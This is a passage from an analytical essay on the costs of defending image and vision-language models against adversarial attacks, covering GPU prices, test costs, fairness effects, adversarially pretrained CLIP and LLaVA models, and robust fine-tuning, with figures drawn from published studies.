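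H100 rental has also become more expensive. The October 2026 rate is about 50% higher than the $3.93 per GPU-hour that AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* uses in an example dated March 2025. Over the same period, buying answers from a hosted model has become cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged this year because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. For developers, training their own defence has therefore become more expensive relative to building on somebody else's hosted model.

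### Cheaper hardware

A developer might save money by choosing a cheaper GPU. In *Survival of the Cheapest*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) compared three GPUs rented from Google. They report that the L4, a small GPU for running finished models, costs 75% less than the older V100 and gives a 20% longer adversarial survival time.

Survival time is how long a model keeps giving correct answers before an attack makes it fail. Meyers and colleagues estimated it with an accelerated failure time model, a method that engineers use to predict when machine parts will break:

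$$S_\theta(t)=S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\varphi}\right),\qquad \varphi=e^{\theta_0x_0+\theta_1x_1+\dots+\theta_nx_n}$$

*S*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) is the probability that the model has not failed after *t* seconds of attack, and *S*₀ is the same curve for a baseline. The *x* values describe the set-up, such as the GPU, the batch size and the strength of the attack, and the θ values are fitted weights. Together they give φ, which lengthens or shortens the time to failure. If φ is 1.2 for the L4 and half the attacks succeed within 10 seconds on a V100, half succeed within 12 seconds on the L4.

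A longer survival time is a poor reason to call the L4 more robust. Survival time measures elapsed time, so anything that slows the attack program can lengthen it without making any image harder to attack. An attacker who has a copy of the network can run the attack on a faster GPU. Meyers and colleagues also applied a simple defence that reduces the number of distinct pixel values, but only on the L4, so the comparison mixes the effects of the hardware and the defence. On all three GPUs, accuracy under attack fell to the level of random guessing.

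The hourly saving is also smaller than 75%. Their price list from December 2023 has the L4 at $0.81 an hour and the V100 at $2.55, a difference of 68%, and a slower GPU may need more hours. The experiment does support the claim that small classifiers reach about the same accuracy on any of these GPUs. A developer with a small model can therefore rent a cheap GPU, but will still have to pay for a defence.

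### The price of testing

AutoAttack, the standard test for a finished image classifier, is cheap to run. Running every part of it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes at most 88 million forward passes. For the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, that takes just over six GPU-hours, which cost about $17 and amount to less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. During development, the easier 40-step attack costs about 15 cents.

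Attacks tailored to a defence require more computation. Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure takes at least 800,000 passes through the diffusion model per image, about 90 times as many passes as AutoAttack makes through a classifier.

Labour probably costs more than either, since somebody has to study the defence and design the attack. If a specialist charges $100 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $4,000, more than twice the price of the training run. Anthropic paid $95,000 to people who tested its first classifiers, enough to cover about 50 such training runs.

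Some newer tests require the developer to train the model again. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, borrowed an idea from privacy research, where a canary is a training example planted to reveal a weakness. Their audit works as follows:

1. A reference model, trained on the original data, identifies training images that a small change could push into another class.
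2. The auditor replaces the label of each chosen image with the reference model's second choice, so that a picture of a cat might carry the label "dog".
3. The developer trains a new model with the defence on the altered data.
4. For every canary that the new model has learned to call by the wrong label, the auditor looks for a small change to the image that brings back the original label.

Jung and Szyller replaced 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set with canaries and tested three kinds of adversarial training:

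| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries returned to their original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART, which emphasises misclassified images | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three methods look almost equally robust in an ordinary test but differ widely in the audit. Jung and Szyller conclude that average robust accuracy hides severe weaknesses. That is plausible, but a 91.1% recovery rate doesn't mean that 91.1% of some group of real images would fail. The canaries are mislabelled pictures chosen because they lie close to another class, and a successful "attack" makes the model give the right answer. A wrong label that the model has memorised might be much easier to overturn than a correct one. The audit is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting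 how often any of them will fail in use.

The audit is also far more expensive than AutoAttack. Clean accuracy under Mądry and colleagues' method fell from 84.2% to 81.2% with the canaries, so a developer would not want to sell the audited model and would need a separate training run for the audit. Jung and Szyller then twice moved the canaries closer to the boundary and retrained, which raised the recovery rate for TRADES to 73.8%. A developer who already has a defended model to use as the reference would need three extra runs for the full procedure, adding about $5,400 at $1,810 per run. A new version of the product would need a new audit.

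Safety-critical products might need much larger tests. Meyers and colleagues write that meeting even the weakest threshold in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, would take billions of test images after every change to a model. Running AutoAttack on one billion small images would cost about $1.7 million at the rate above, excluding the cost of collecting and labelling them, and a model with 74% robust accuracy would still fail the test.

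### Research groups with small budgets

A few thousand dollars may be a routine expense for a company, but it may be a university group's whole budget. Meyers and colleagues worked with a $1,000 research grant from Google. They spent about $900 of it on their main experiments, with 88% of that going to GPUs and the rest to storage and monitoring. At $2.74 an hour, the amount they spent on GPUs would buy about 290 hours on an H100, less than a third of what the best CIFAR-10 model needs.

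A small budget limits what a group can find out. Meyers and colleagues tested one network and one single-step attack, and they say that testing more networks would have meant testing fewer GPUs. Because of limited compute, Debenedetti and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested their language-model defence on just 40 harmful requests. These limits weaken the evidence for everyone who relies on published research to choose a defence.

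Even groups with enough money can't always rent a GPU. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who already had some were keeping it despite higher prices. The alternative was a one-year contract, which is of little use to a group that needs 660 hours. Large companies with long contracts can run extra experiments whenever they like, so they are more likely to set the records and to decide which defences are tested thoroughly.

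### When phones do the training

In federated learning, a developer trains a model on its users' devices. A server sends the current model to many phones or sensors, each device trains the model on local data, and the server averages the changes the devices send back. The users' data stay on the devices, and the developer rents fewer GPUs.

In federated adversarial training, the devices also run the attack steps. With ten steps, training takes about 7.7 times as long, so ten minutes becomes about 77. If a phone draws five watts while training, it uses 6.4 watt-hours, or around 40% of a typical 15 watt-hour battery. Ordinary training would use about 5%. The owner pays for the electricity and the battery wear. The cost per phone is small, but the owner may never have agreed to it. The drain is a bigger problem for a sensor that runs for years on one battery, because it can't recharge overnight.

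In *Federated Robustness Propagation* (2021), Hong, Wang and colleagues proposed that only devices with enough computing power use adversarial training, while the others train in the ordinary way. The method then passes robustness to the weaker devices through the network's batch-normalisation layers, which use averages from the training data to rescale the numbers moving between other layers. Owners of cheap phones therefore get some of the benefit of the extra computation done on other people's more powerful phones.

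The simpler alternative is to leave out devices that can't keep up. Their owners save electricity, but the model isn't trained on their data. If people with older phones also live in different places or photograph different things, the model will probably work less well for them.

### Users who get more wrong answers

A defence can cost users more than it costs the developer, because it can make the model less accurate on ordinary images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is about six points less accurate on these images than the best undefended one, which means about 60,000 more mistakes per million queries. If each mistake costs somebody one cent, users' losses pass the $1,810 training bill after about three million queries. The losses keep growing as long as the model is in use, while the developer pays for training only once per version.

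These mistakes aren't spread evenly across classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues broke down the results of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by class. The network had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy on automobiles, but only 65% and 17% on cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures of each, so a shortage of cat pictures can't explain the gap, and ordinary training produced a smaller one.

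A small example shows how adversarial training can create one. Suppose a classifier uses one boundary to sort numbers into two equally common classes. The compact class centres on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the spread-out class centres on +1 with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move any number by 0.5. A boundary at −0.17 makes the fewest mistakes on unaltered inputs, while a boundary at +0.12 makes the fewest under attack.

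| Boundary and test | Errors in the compact class | Errors in the spread-out class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boundary, unaltered inputs | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary boundary, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Robust boundary, unaltered inputs | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| Robust boundary, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Moving the boundary lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but only the compact class benefits. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the spread-out class does worse both with and without an attack.

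Ma, Wang and Liu found in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022) that adversarial training with a larger perturbation limit increased the differences in robust accuracy between classes. Xu and colleagues proposed measuring each class's errors during training and giving the weaker classes more weight or a larger perturbation limit. This can help a weaker class such as cats, but in the example above, any move away from the robust boundary raises the average error under attack. A developer competing on a leaderboard that ranks models by average robust accuracy has little reason to make such a move.

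Classes in a real product can correspond to groups of people. Meyers (2025) notes in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the model with the best average results may not be the most accurate for a marginalised group. If a robust face-recognition system gained most of its accuracy under attack on the faces it already handled well, other people would be falsely rejected and successfully impersonated more often, while paying the same price for the service.

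### Skipping the defence

A developer can avoid all these training and testing costs by selling an undefended model, and it can also advertise higher clean accuracy. Buyers may not notice the difference, because an undefended model works well until somebody attacks it. A buyer who wants to know how robust the model is has to run the tests, and needs a copy of the network to run AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. If several buyers test the same model, each pays for the same work.

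Attacking such a model costs almost nothing. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour and the speed assumed above, one dollar pays for about 350,000 ten-step attacks on an undefended WideResNet-70-16.

Whether a developer gains by skipping a defence depends on how much of the harm it would bear. Suppose a defence costs $1,810 and would prevent half of all successful attacks. Without it, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, and the defence would prevent $5,000 of it, so it is worth buying for society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lost customers or legal liability, its own expected saving is $500, which is less than the defence costs, so it does better without it.

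The other nine-tenths falls on the operator, the users and people who never chose the product. A taxi company can ask its supplier for test results or run its own defence on every camera frame. A pedestrian can do neither, and doesn't know which model controls the car.

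## Can one provider pay once for everyone?

One provider can do much of the adversarial training for other developers, at least for images. Developers have already built robust products on adversarially trained models without making any adversarial examples themselves. This saves computation overall only if hundreds or thousands of tasks share the model, and some tasks gain more robustness than others. The proofs that it can work cover only a narrow family of artificial tasks.

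### The proposal and its break-even point

In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) propose that a large company adversarially pretrain a foundation model once, then recover the cost by licensing the model or charging for queries to it through an API. Downstream developers would adapt the model with ordinary methods that need little computation and "enjoy free adversarial robustness". Kumano and colleagues also expect faster methods to bring the computation needed for adversarial training close to that of ordinary training. That is optimistic, since even one-step adversarial training takes about twice as long per epoch as ordinary training.

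The proposal has other advantages. Robust learning often needs far more images than a downstream developer has, while a provider already trains on images from the whole web. A provider can also protect many products at once by hardening a pretrained encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers for later parts to work with. Many products reuse such an encoder, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) points out that attacks on it can affect any downstream model that uses it.

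Some downstream developers would also struggle to do adversarial training themselves. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its language part was trained to work with one fixed image encoder, so according to the paper, adversarially training that encoder would mean retraining the whole model.

Whether the proposal saves computation depends on how many tasks share the extra cost of pretraining:

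$$\text{tasks needed}=\frac{\text{extra cost of adversarial pretraining}}{\text{saving per task}}$$

Let one unit be the computation needed to adapt a model to one task by ordinary training. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eight units, so a developer who can use ordinary training instead saves about seven. Suppose ordinary pretraining takes 1,000 units and adversarial pretraining takes five times as much. The provider then uses an extra 4,000 units, which developers' savings offset after about 571 tasks (4,000/7).

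| Case | Extra pretraining | Saved per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining takes 5 times as much | 4,000 | 7 | 571 |
| Pretraining takes 10 times as much | 9,000 | 7 | 1,286 |
| As in the first row, but each developer still needs half of the usual adversarial training | 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 |

The assumed 1,000 units is low for a real foundation model. OpenAI's CLIP, which many other models build on, processed about 12.8 billion images in training. Adapting it to 50,000 photographs over ten epochs would mean processing 500,000 images, so pretraining would take about 25,600 units. At five times that compute, the provider would need about 14,600 tasks.

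These totals count only tasks whose developers would otherwise have used adversarial training, because a developer who would have skipped it gains robustness from the shared model but saves no computation. The price needed to cover the provider's costs also depends on the number of customers. In the 571-task case, 2,000 customers could cover those costs by paying two units each, for a net saving of five units each. With 400 customers, each would have to pay ten units, more than the seven they would save.

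### A proof for a one-layer model

The calculation assumes that robustness persists when a developer adapts the model. Kumano and colleagues studied this assumption for in-context learning, where a model learns a new task from labelled examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but simplified it, including by reducing it to a single layer, so that they could solve for its best parameters exactly.

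In each pretraining task, one feature of the input always equals the correct label, +1 or −1, and the others correlate only weakly with it. The strong feature represents something a person would notice, such as an object's shape, and the weak ones represent faint patterns in the pixels. The strong feature's position changes from task to task, so the model has to find it from the examples. The examples are unaltered, but an attacker can change every feature of the new input by up to ε.

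Kumano and colleagues proved that ordinary pretraining leads the model to give every feature the same weight. Adversarial pretraining leads it to weight each feature by how strongly that feature matches the labels in the examples. Take an input with one strong feature of size 1 and 100 weak features of size 0.1, and let the attacker change each by 0.15:

| Pretraining | Evidence for the correct answer | Most that an attack can remove |
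|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 | 101 × 0.15 = 15.2 |
| Adversarial | 1 + 100 × 0.1² = 2 | (1 + 100 × 0.1) × 0.15 = 1.7 |

The attack defeats the ordinary model but not the adversarially pretrained one. More generally, if strong features have size α and weak ones have size β, an attack of about size β defeats the ordinary model once there are roughly α/β weak features for each strong one. The adversarially pretrained model withstands the attack until there are about (α/β)². With α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, these thresholds are 20 and 400, although the proof leaves out constant factors.

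Adversarial pretraining fails when there are too many weak features, because the best parameters are all zero and the model gives no answer. If the weak features are at most 0.1 in size, this happens with 20 features only when training uses attacks of about 0.95, nearly as large as the strong feature. With 10,000 features, attacks of 0.08 are enough. Kumano and colleagues consider such an imbalance unrealistic. They also note that features in real images range gradually from strong to weak, so it's hard to say whether a photograph exceeds the limit.

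Their tests on real images gave mixed results. On two-class tasks with handwritten digits, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93%. On two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34%, which is still below the 50% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

The proof also concerns the model's average margin, which is how far its score falls on the correct side on average. A model that is right by 10 on one input and wrong by 1 on nine others has a positive average margin but only 10% accuracy.

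### A proof for deeper models

In October 2026, Kumano published a stronger result that covers transformers with many layers and measures error directly. Each task has two classes, and its inputs have the form

$$x = y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

Here *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and *a* is a list of *d* random numbers with mean μ and covariance Σ. Every task has the same μ and Σ, but *U* is a random rotation that changes with each task. An unseen task therefore has the same distribution of points turned in a new direction, and the model has to work out that direction from the examples.

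The most robust classifier possible for such a task adds up the features with weights *U*(Σ + τ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>μ, where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's strength. If the features vary independently, a feature with mean μ<sub>*i*</sub> and variance *v*<sub>*i*</sub> gets the weight μ<sub>*i*</sub>/(*v*<sub>*i*</sub> + τ). Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and the attacker can make a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.51, which gives τ = 1:

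| Classifier | Weight of the strong feature | Weight of the faint feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 1 | 10 | 92% | 1% |
| Best under attack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85% | 69% |

The ordinary classifier relies heavily on the faint feature because that feature varies little. An attacker can easily overwhelm it, so the robust classifier gives it little weight and loses seven points of clean accuracy.

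Kumano proved that a deep enough transformer, adversarially pretrained on *T* tasks with *N* examples each, comes close to the best possible robust error on any task in this family:

$$\text{robust error}-\text{best possible robust error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

The provider controls the first term, and halving it takes four times as many pretraining tasks. The second term depends on the number of examples in the prompt, so a downstream developer with few examples may still get a poor result however many pretraining tasks the provider uses. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the data and the model, so it can't give an actual error rate.

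The theorem requires the attack to be too small to cancel the mean entirely. It also requires the model to have at least as many layers as there are different variances among the useful features (two in the example above), because each layer lets the model take account of one more variance. This requirement may be stricter than necessary, since two layers were nearly optimal in one experiment with ten such variances. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best parameters, which Kumano proved only for gradient-based training of a two-layer model with most of its parameters fixed in advance.

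Even with unlimited tasks and examples, ordinary pretraining generally doesn't learn the robust weights, because it learns the best weights for unaltered inputs. Ordinary and adversarial pretraining lead to the same classifier only when all the useful features have the same variance. Otherwise, adversarial pretraining permanently lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, as in the example.

Robustness also requires more examples in the prompt. When the attack is almost strong enough to cancel the mean, robust prediction needs about √*d* examples to come within a fixed distance of its best possible error, where *d* is the number of values in each input, while ordinary prediction needs only one. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth for models trained from scratch, so pretraining on other tasks hasn't removed it. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, which makes √*d* about 388,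 but the number of examples needed also depends on an unknown constant.

Experiments on artificial data with 100 features show the same pattern. These are results for ten-layer models pretrained on 1,000 tasks, given as clean and robust accuracy:

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
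| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

Going from 10 to 100 examples made the ordinary model more accurate but less robust, probably because it learned to exploit the faint features.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers of a more standard kind, which the theorem doesn't cover, on photographs of objects that they had not seen in pretraining:

| Photographs | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
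|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The tasks had only two classes, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely above that, and achieving it lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. The Caltech-256 result is more convincing. Both tests were also simpler than real image classification, because Kumano compressed every picture into 512 numbers and attacked those numbers instead of the pixels.

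### Early robust pretraining

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried robust pretraining on CIFAR-10. They pretrained parts of a ResNet-50 on puzzles that need no labels, such as working out how far someone has rotated a picture. They then trained the whole network to classify the images, which is called fine-tuning. These are their results for the rotation puzzle:

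| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial | 99 | 84.7% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 45 | 86.7% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 46 | 85.7% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 92 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Here, robust and ordinary pretraining both cut the number of epochs from 99 to about 50, and ordinary pretraining gave slightly better accuracy. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the saving as a benefit of robust pretraining. With another puzzle, filling in missing patches, robust pretraining had a small advantage over ordinary pretraining, taking 50 epochs instead of 60 and raising robust accuracy by 0.6 points.

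On these figures, the proposal would be unlikely to save as much computation as it requires. The developer still has to run adversarial fine-tuning, and an ordinary pretrained model would provide most of the saving anyway. Ordinary fine-tuning, which would have saved the most, erased the robustness. However, Chen and colleagues pretrained on the same small set of images that they used for fine-tuning, so their network could learn little from pretraining that it couldn't learn from the final task. A large provider would use far more varied data.

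### Hardening CLIP at the end or from the start

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a developer compares its numbers with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. This zero-shot classification needs no training for the new task, so there is no new training that could erase the model's robustness.

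The method of hardening CLIP that takes the least compute is a short round of adversarial training after its ordinary pretraining. Two methods, TeCoA and FARE, do this on ImageNet. TeCoA trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the names of their classes. FARE trains the encoder, without labels, to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one.

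FARE takes two epochs on ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images. Even with ten attack steps per image, this is only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. If pretraining takes the estimated 25,600 units, FARE would break even after eight tasks.

FARE also makes retraining less necessary than *Dithering Defense* suggests. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, reports that a developer can put the hardened encoder into LLaVA-13B, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest. The paper reports only clean performance at that size, because attacking the model would have taken too much computation.

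Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested the full proposal by training a CLIP model adversarially from the start. They first trained the text encoder in the ordinary way and fixed its parameters. They then attacked each picture so that it would match the wrong caption, and trained the image encoder to match it with the right one. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, learned from DataComp-1B, which the largest AdvXL models also used, in three stages:

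| Image width | Attack steps | Limit | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Training took about four days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Wang and colleagues write that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times as much compute, but their run needed less because most of the images were small and were attacked for only two steps. It took about 2.7 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same schedule, measured in passes through the image encoder. Using that multiple lowers the break-even point from 571 tasks to about 240, or from 14,600 to about 6,100 with the larger estimate for pretraining.

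This table gives clean and robust accuracy in zero-shot classification, with a limit of 4/255. The researchers tested robustness on 1,000 images from each dataset:

| Model | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT (satellite images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| CLIP hardened with TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| CLIP hardened with FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
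| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more robust than the best earlier model and has almost the same clean accuracy. The robustness gap is even larger when the task is to identify car models. Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet, the only dataset used to harden them.

The comparison favours ΔCLIP in some ways, because it is a larger network than the hardened CLIP models, uses higher-resolution images and was trained on different data. The data matter a lot for cars, where an ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION-400M has 89.6% clean accuracy, ten points more than OpenAI's. Without an undefended copy of ΔCLIP trained on the same data, it's impossible to say how much of the gain comes from adversarial pretraining.

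ΔCLIP performs very poorly on satellite images. Its robust accuracy is lower than TeCoA's or FARE's, and its clean accuracy is more than 20 points below that of OpenAI's CLIP. A company that maps farmland would therefore benefit little from this provider's investment. Including a larger share of satellite images in pretraining might help, but the provider would have to know in advance that it would have such customers.

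### What other models inherit from a robust encoder

Wang and colleagues also built versions of LLaVA on each encoder. ΔLLaVA uses ΔCLIP and has no adversarial training of its own. Δ²LLaVA adds a second round, in which the researchers attack the image to make the model predict the wrong next word and train it to predict the right one. These are the scores for answering questions from a benchmark called VQAv2:

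| Model | No attack | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA, second round at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA, second round at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness came from the shared encoder. The milder second round added 5.3 points at 4/255 and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The stronger one added 11.3 points at 8/255, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and made image captions slightly worse under the weaker attack.

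A downstream developer who only needs protection at 4/255 could reasonably skip the second round, though it might be worth having if they expect stronger attacks. In another test, attackers tried to make the models produce exact sentences, such as a false warning to sell stocks. With changes of up to 16/255, they succeeded 20% of the time against the milder Δ²LLaVA and 3.3% of the time against the stronger one, though these rates come from only 60 attempts per model.

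The stronger second round took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs, far less computation than pretraining ΔCLIP. But a developer can't simply substitute it for the provider's work. When Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model stopped working.

In that project, the same researchers trained the encoder and built the products. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) came closer to the proposed division of labour. They built LLaVA models around two large encoders that another group had trained with the AdvXL method from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, and did no further adversarial training.

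Their first experiment was a compatibility test that needed little compute. They fitted a single linear layer to translate each robust encoder's output into CLIP's format, then attacked the combination with changes of up to 1/255. Smaller encoders that were adversarially trained only on ImageNet lost much of their robustness and scored below 60% on every dataset. The two large encoders kept theirs, which suggests that a provider has to train at scale before others can reuse the result.

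The LLaVA models show what the borrowed encoders gained and lost. The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100:

| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions at 4/255 | Reading text in images, no attack | Reading text at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1% | 0% |
| CLIP hardened with FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4% | 9.7% |
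| Larger AdvXL encoder | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3% | 14.5% |

Captions from the AdvXL model scored more than twice as high under attack as those from the FARE model. But the AdvXL model lost almost half of ordinary CLIP's ability to read text in unaltered images, so it would be a poor basis for a product that scans receipts. The developer also has to train the language part around the new encoder. Malik and colleagues found that this worked better on complex questions than inserting a hardened encoder into a finished model.

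### Newer attempts

A CLIP model's text encoder needs its own protection. ΔCLIP's adversarial training covered only the image encoder, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that CLIP models resist attacks on both images and text only if both encoders are made robust. The paper also applied FARE's approach to larger CLIP models, including one with the same ViT-g/14 architecture as the largest AdvXL model. Making the text encoder robust only minimally reduced performance on images, so a provider could offer both kinds of protection in one model.

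Newer work still hardens finished models instead of training robust ones from scratch. *AdvFLYP*, from 2026, adversarially fine-tunes a small CLIP model on a million captioned pictures from the web. This dataset is more varied than ImageNet but less than a thousandth the size of the one used for ΔCLIP. Kumano's October 2026 paper says the practical value of robust foundation models at modern pretraining scale is still unknown, and calls on large organisations to run the experiments.

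## What must the users of a centrally hardened model still pay?

Downstream developers who start from a hardened model still have to adapt it, test it, and sometimes train it against attacks again. Adapting it takes the least computation when they leave the shared model unchanged and train one new layer. This keeps much of the robustness if the new images resemble the provider's. If they don't, the finished product may work well on ordinary images but fail almost every time under attack. The product also inherits any weakness in the shared model, as does everything else built on it.

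### When robustness survives adaptation

A developer can adapt an encoder by freezing it and training a linear head, a single layer that turns the encoder's numbers into a score for each class. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that such a classifier is safe if an attack can't move the encoder's numbers far. Let *g*(*x*) be those numbers for an image *x*, *W*<sub>*y*</sub> the head's weights for class *y*, and *f*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) the resulting score. If the classifier answers *y*, an allowed change δ can't alter the answer as long as

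$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

If "cat" scores 3 points higher than "dog" and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, an attack must move the encoder's output by more than 1.5 to change the answer to "dog".

A second theorem covers the average over many images. Let *S* be the furthest that an attack can move the encoder's numbers, averaged over the images. With the usual classification loss,

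$$\text{loss under attack}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\,S\,\max_i\|W_i\|_2$$

A provider can therefore lower *S* once and help every linear head that developers later put on the encoder. Developers can also help by penalising large weights. In one test, with an encoder hardened on CIFAR-100 and a head trained for CIFAR-10, this penalty cut the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46 without any attack steps in training.

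However, the limits are loose. Without the penalty, the second formula allowed a rise of 8.6 in that test, more than ten times the actual rise. The first formula guaranteed the answers for 13.4% of the images, while the answers for 42.2% withstood the attack.

### New data and full fine-tuning

*S* depends on the images as well as the encoder. Nern and colleagues took two hardened encoders and adapted them with ordinary training, either by adding a linear head or by fine-tuning the whole network. The last two columns give clean and robust accuracy:

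| Hardened on | New task | *S* before adaptation | Linear head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenery) | 1.05 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.2 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |

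In the first row, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 23 points but destroyed nearly all the robustness, as it had for Chen and colleagues in 2020.

The last row shows the opposite problem. The second encoder's *S* was 1.27 on ImageNet's own photographs but 53.2 on small grey pictures of clothing, enlarged to its input size. Its robustness did not extend to pictures so unlike those it was trained on. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered *S* to 9.0 and restored much of the robustness.

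*S* requires no labels, so a developer can measure it before collecting any. If it is much higher on the new images than on the provider's, a linear head probably won't be robust. But Nern and colleagues found that *S* didn't predict robustness after full fine-tuning, so the developer still has to fine-tune the model and attack it to test that.

*S* also depends on the threat model, because it measures movement only under the changes the tester allows. The LLaVA model built on ΔCLIP, for example, lost 18.5 points when the limit rose from 4/255 to 8/255. A provider could train against stronger attacks from the start, but *LORE* (2025) reports substantial losses of clean accuracy when hardening a CLIP encoder, particularly at larger limits. Every customer would lose that accuracy, including those who only need protection from weak attacks.

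### Robust fine-tuning

A developer who needs more robustness than the shared model provides can adapt it with adversarial training, which researchers call robust fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all the widely used pretrained models in public repositories are undefended, which means many developers have to start from one of these.

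This can fail so badly that the model never learns the task. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six ordinary networks on five small datasets for 50 epochs, with seven attack steps per update. At a limit of 8/255, a ConvNeXt network trained to distinguish 100 types of aircraft ended with 1.6% clean accuracy, compared with about 1% for guessing.

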